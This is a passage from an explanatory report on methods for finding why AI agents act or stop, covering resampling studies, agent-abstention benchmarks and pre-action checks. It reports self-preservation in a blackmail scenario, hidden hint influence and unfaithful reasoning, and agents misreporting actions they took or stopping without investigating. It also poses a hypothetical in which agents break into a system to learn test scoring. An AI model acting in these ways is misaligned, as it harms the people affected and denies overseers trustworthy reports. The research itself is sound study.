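In the other 40 runs, the model makes the same complaint in different words, and 36 of these end at the shop. If the researchers counted all 100 runs, the shop's share would be 0.6 and the importance only 0.311, because those 40 runs would count as lacking the sentence even though they contain its idea.

Now take the sentence before it, "The shop is a few buildings away." With this sentence, 60% of runs end at the shop, and with a different one in its place, 58% do. Its importance is about 0.001:

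| Sentence | Runs ending at the shop, with the sentence | With a different thought instead | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is a few buildings away | 60% | 58% | 0.001 |
| The kitchen's coffee isn't worth drinking | 90% | 40% | 0.751 |

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt generally had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

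One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning was leading toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

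The method takes a lot of computation. At 100 runs per sentence, explaining one answer from a 144-sentence text takes 14,400 runs. The method also needs a model whose answer varies, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. If an agent went to the shop on every run, every sentence would score zero. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't fully handle independent sufficient causes, such as the two that kept the coffee agent out of the kitchen.

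### Stated reasons with little effect

When researchers remove an idea from a model's written reasoning, the model may return to it a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore regenerate the text until the idea no longer returns, and count how many attempts this takes. They used the method on a scenario in which an AI agent blackmails someone by threatening to reveal an affair, apparently to preserve itself. They studied 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models.

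The texts included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, close to that of the shop's distance in the invented example. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models used self-preservation to rationalise the decision.

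This is good evidence that the stated reason had little effect, though a reader would probably have taken it for the main motive. It doesn't rule out the motive itself, because a goal can affect a plan without appearing in the text.

Macar and colleagues found such an effect with hints. They collected 40 reasoning texts in which a model had adopted a wrong answer that the hint attributed to a professor, without mentioning the professor. They then gave the same model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of one of these texts, and let it continue. The more of the text they included, the more often the model reached the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less frequently when it had the hint.

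The hint's influence was therefore in the text, but a reader could not have recognised it. Such a text may do well on a statistical test of completeness without showing why the model chose the answer.

The same researchers had a model decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. They compared thousands of reasoning texts to see which remarks affected the decision and how often the model made them about each candidate. Calling a candidate overqualified, for instance, made rejection much more likely. A rejected candidate who read that remark would learn of a real influence on the decision, but would need a comparison of many decisions to find out whether their name had made the model more likely to write it.

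### What users see of the reasoning

These methods need the full reasoning text, which users of commercial models often don't get. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers paid for the models' internal reasoning, but OpenAI instead offered a short summary that was often empty, so they assessed only the final answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared a small sample of summaries with the underlying reasoning on maths problems and found that the summaries were much shorter and could omit the mathematics entirely.

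Little evidence yet shows which considerations summaries leave out when an agent chooses between options. The maths examples show only that a summary can miss the substance of the reasoning. Such an omission matters more for an agent's choice than for a maths problem, because a reader can check a solution without the reasoning but may have only the summary to explain why an agent passed over an option.

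Publishing the full text might not solve the problem. Korbak and colleagues worry that developers would then try to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment by training models to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make the text less faithful. They do not recommend for or against publication.

### Whether an agent had grounds for stopping

A log records an agent's actions even if the agent never explains them. When an agent decides not to act, the log shows only that nothing happened, so any evidence of the reason has to come from what the agent looked at beforehand and what it wrote.

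*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task is the same except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

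The researchers tested 17 models, which passed 45.7% of the pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should not. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when the evidence conflicted. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

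Like Debrief's deletions, each pair of tasks isolates one fact. If an agent acts in one task and stops in the other, the changed fact is probably the reason. But each model attempted each task only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

When agents should have stopped, the results were:

| | The agent refused or asked for clarification | The agent did neither |
|---|---|---|
| It did not take the critical action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
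| It took the action | 2.6% | 19.7% |

In the upper right cell, the agent did no harm, but the user got no explanation and might not notice that the task was unfinished. The lower left cell is the most dangerous because the agent claimed to have held back from an action it had taken. For example, some agents cancelled a flight and then pointed out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When users only asked for information, there was no critical action, so the researchers judged only the agent's words.

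In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the task, the agent had received that reason from a tool and went ahead anyway. A fact's presence in the log therefore doesn't show that the agent took it into account.

An agent can also stop without good grounds. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases. In 175 of them, the agent should take no action, but it passes only if it first gathers the evidence that shows why. The researchers call this investigated non-action. In the coffee case, an agent that skipped Ann's office without checking whether she was in would fail, even if she was out.

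SafeActBench keeps a ledger of each fact the agent has established, where it came from and what it is about. Suppose a customer wants a refund for charge C2. If the agent looks up charge C1 and finds the same amount, SafeActBench doesn't count that as evidence about C2. A program then compares the ledger with the agent's actions, without relying on the agent's reasoning or another language model's judgement.

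Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two sets of supporting software. The resulting agents passed 34.3% to 72.6% of the cases in which they should have investigated and then decided not to act. In 21.7% to 62.9% of these cases, the agent stopped before completing the investigation. Some of the same agents scored above 95% on a separate set of questions, where they only had to judge a proposed action from the facts provided. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 97.7% on those questions but 34.3% on the cases that required investigation. The ability to recognize an unjustified action evidently doesn't ensure that an agent will look for the facts it needs.

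The researchers also tested three of the agents on 43 cases that called for an action, but hid a decisive record in each case. The agents acted less often than before, but still about half the time. They acted even less often when the person making the request claimed to have checked the record and found it satisfactory. One agent, for example, acted in 23 cases when the record was missing and in six when the person also made this claim. If that agent explained that it had stopped because the record was missing, it would be leaving out the claim that changed its decision in many of these cases.

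The ledger records what information an agent had and what it did next. Lin and colleagues state that neither establishes what the model relied on.

### Recording what was missing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, want agents to create a record at the moment they stop. They argue that common tests reward agents for completing tasks and so encourage them to guess. An agent that guesses usually leaves no record of what it didn't know. Under their proposal, a check before each consequential action looks for three kinds of gap:

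| Gap | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A required detail is missing | The user says "give Sarah a bonus" without an amount | The agent asks for the amount |
| The agent can't confirm a fact it depends on | A web page doesn't show whether a payment went through | The agent checks once, then hands over to a person |
| Nobody has approved this particular step | The next step would commit the user to a contract | The agent explains the consequences and asks for approval |

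The check blocks the action and records which condition failed, how the agent responded and what happened next. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, such checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. They scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised actions, so they also obstructed some legitimate work.

This record is more reliable than a reason the model writes, because the failed condition blocked the action, much as a false precondition does in a BDI program. But it covers only the conditions that designers included. If the model itself decides not to act, the check has nothing to block, and the reason is available only from the model's own text.

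### Inferring motives from a very large record

Suppose hundreds of agents taking a security test break into a computer system that isn't part of the test, and investigators have every message the agents sent one another. In many of the messages, agents write that they want to find out how the test is scored.

The record is large enough for the investigators to check whether many agents stated the same purpose and whether it fits what they did. If so, finding out how the scoring worked is a plausible motive for the break-in. But the messages contain only what agents wrote to one another, and agents that read each other's messages may repeat a purpose without having formed it independently. The investigators also can't tell from messages alone whether an agent would still have joined in if it had already known how the scoring worked. To find out, they would have to rerun the agents with only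 that fact changed.
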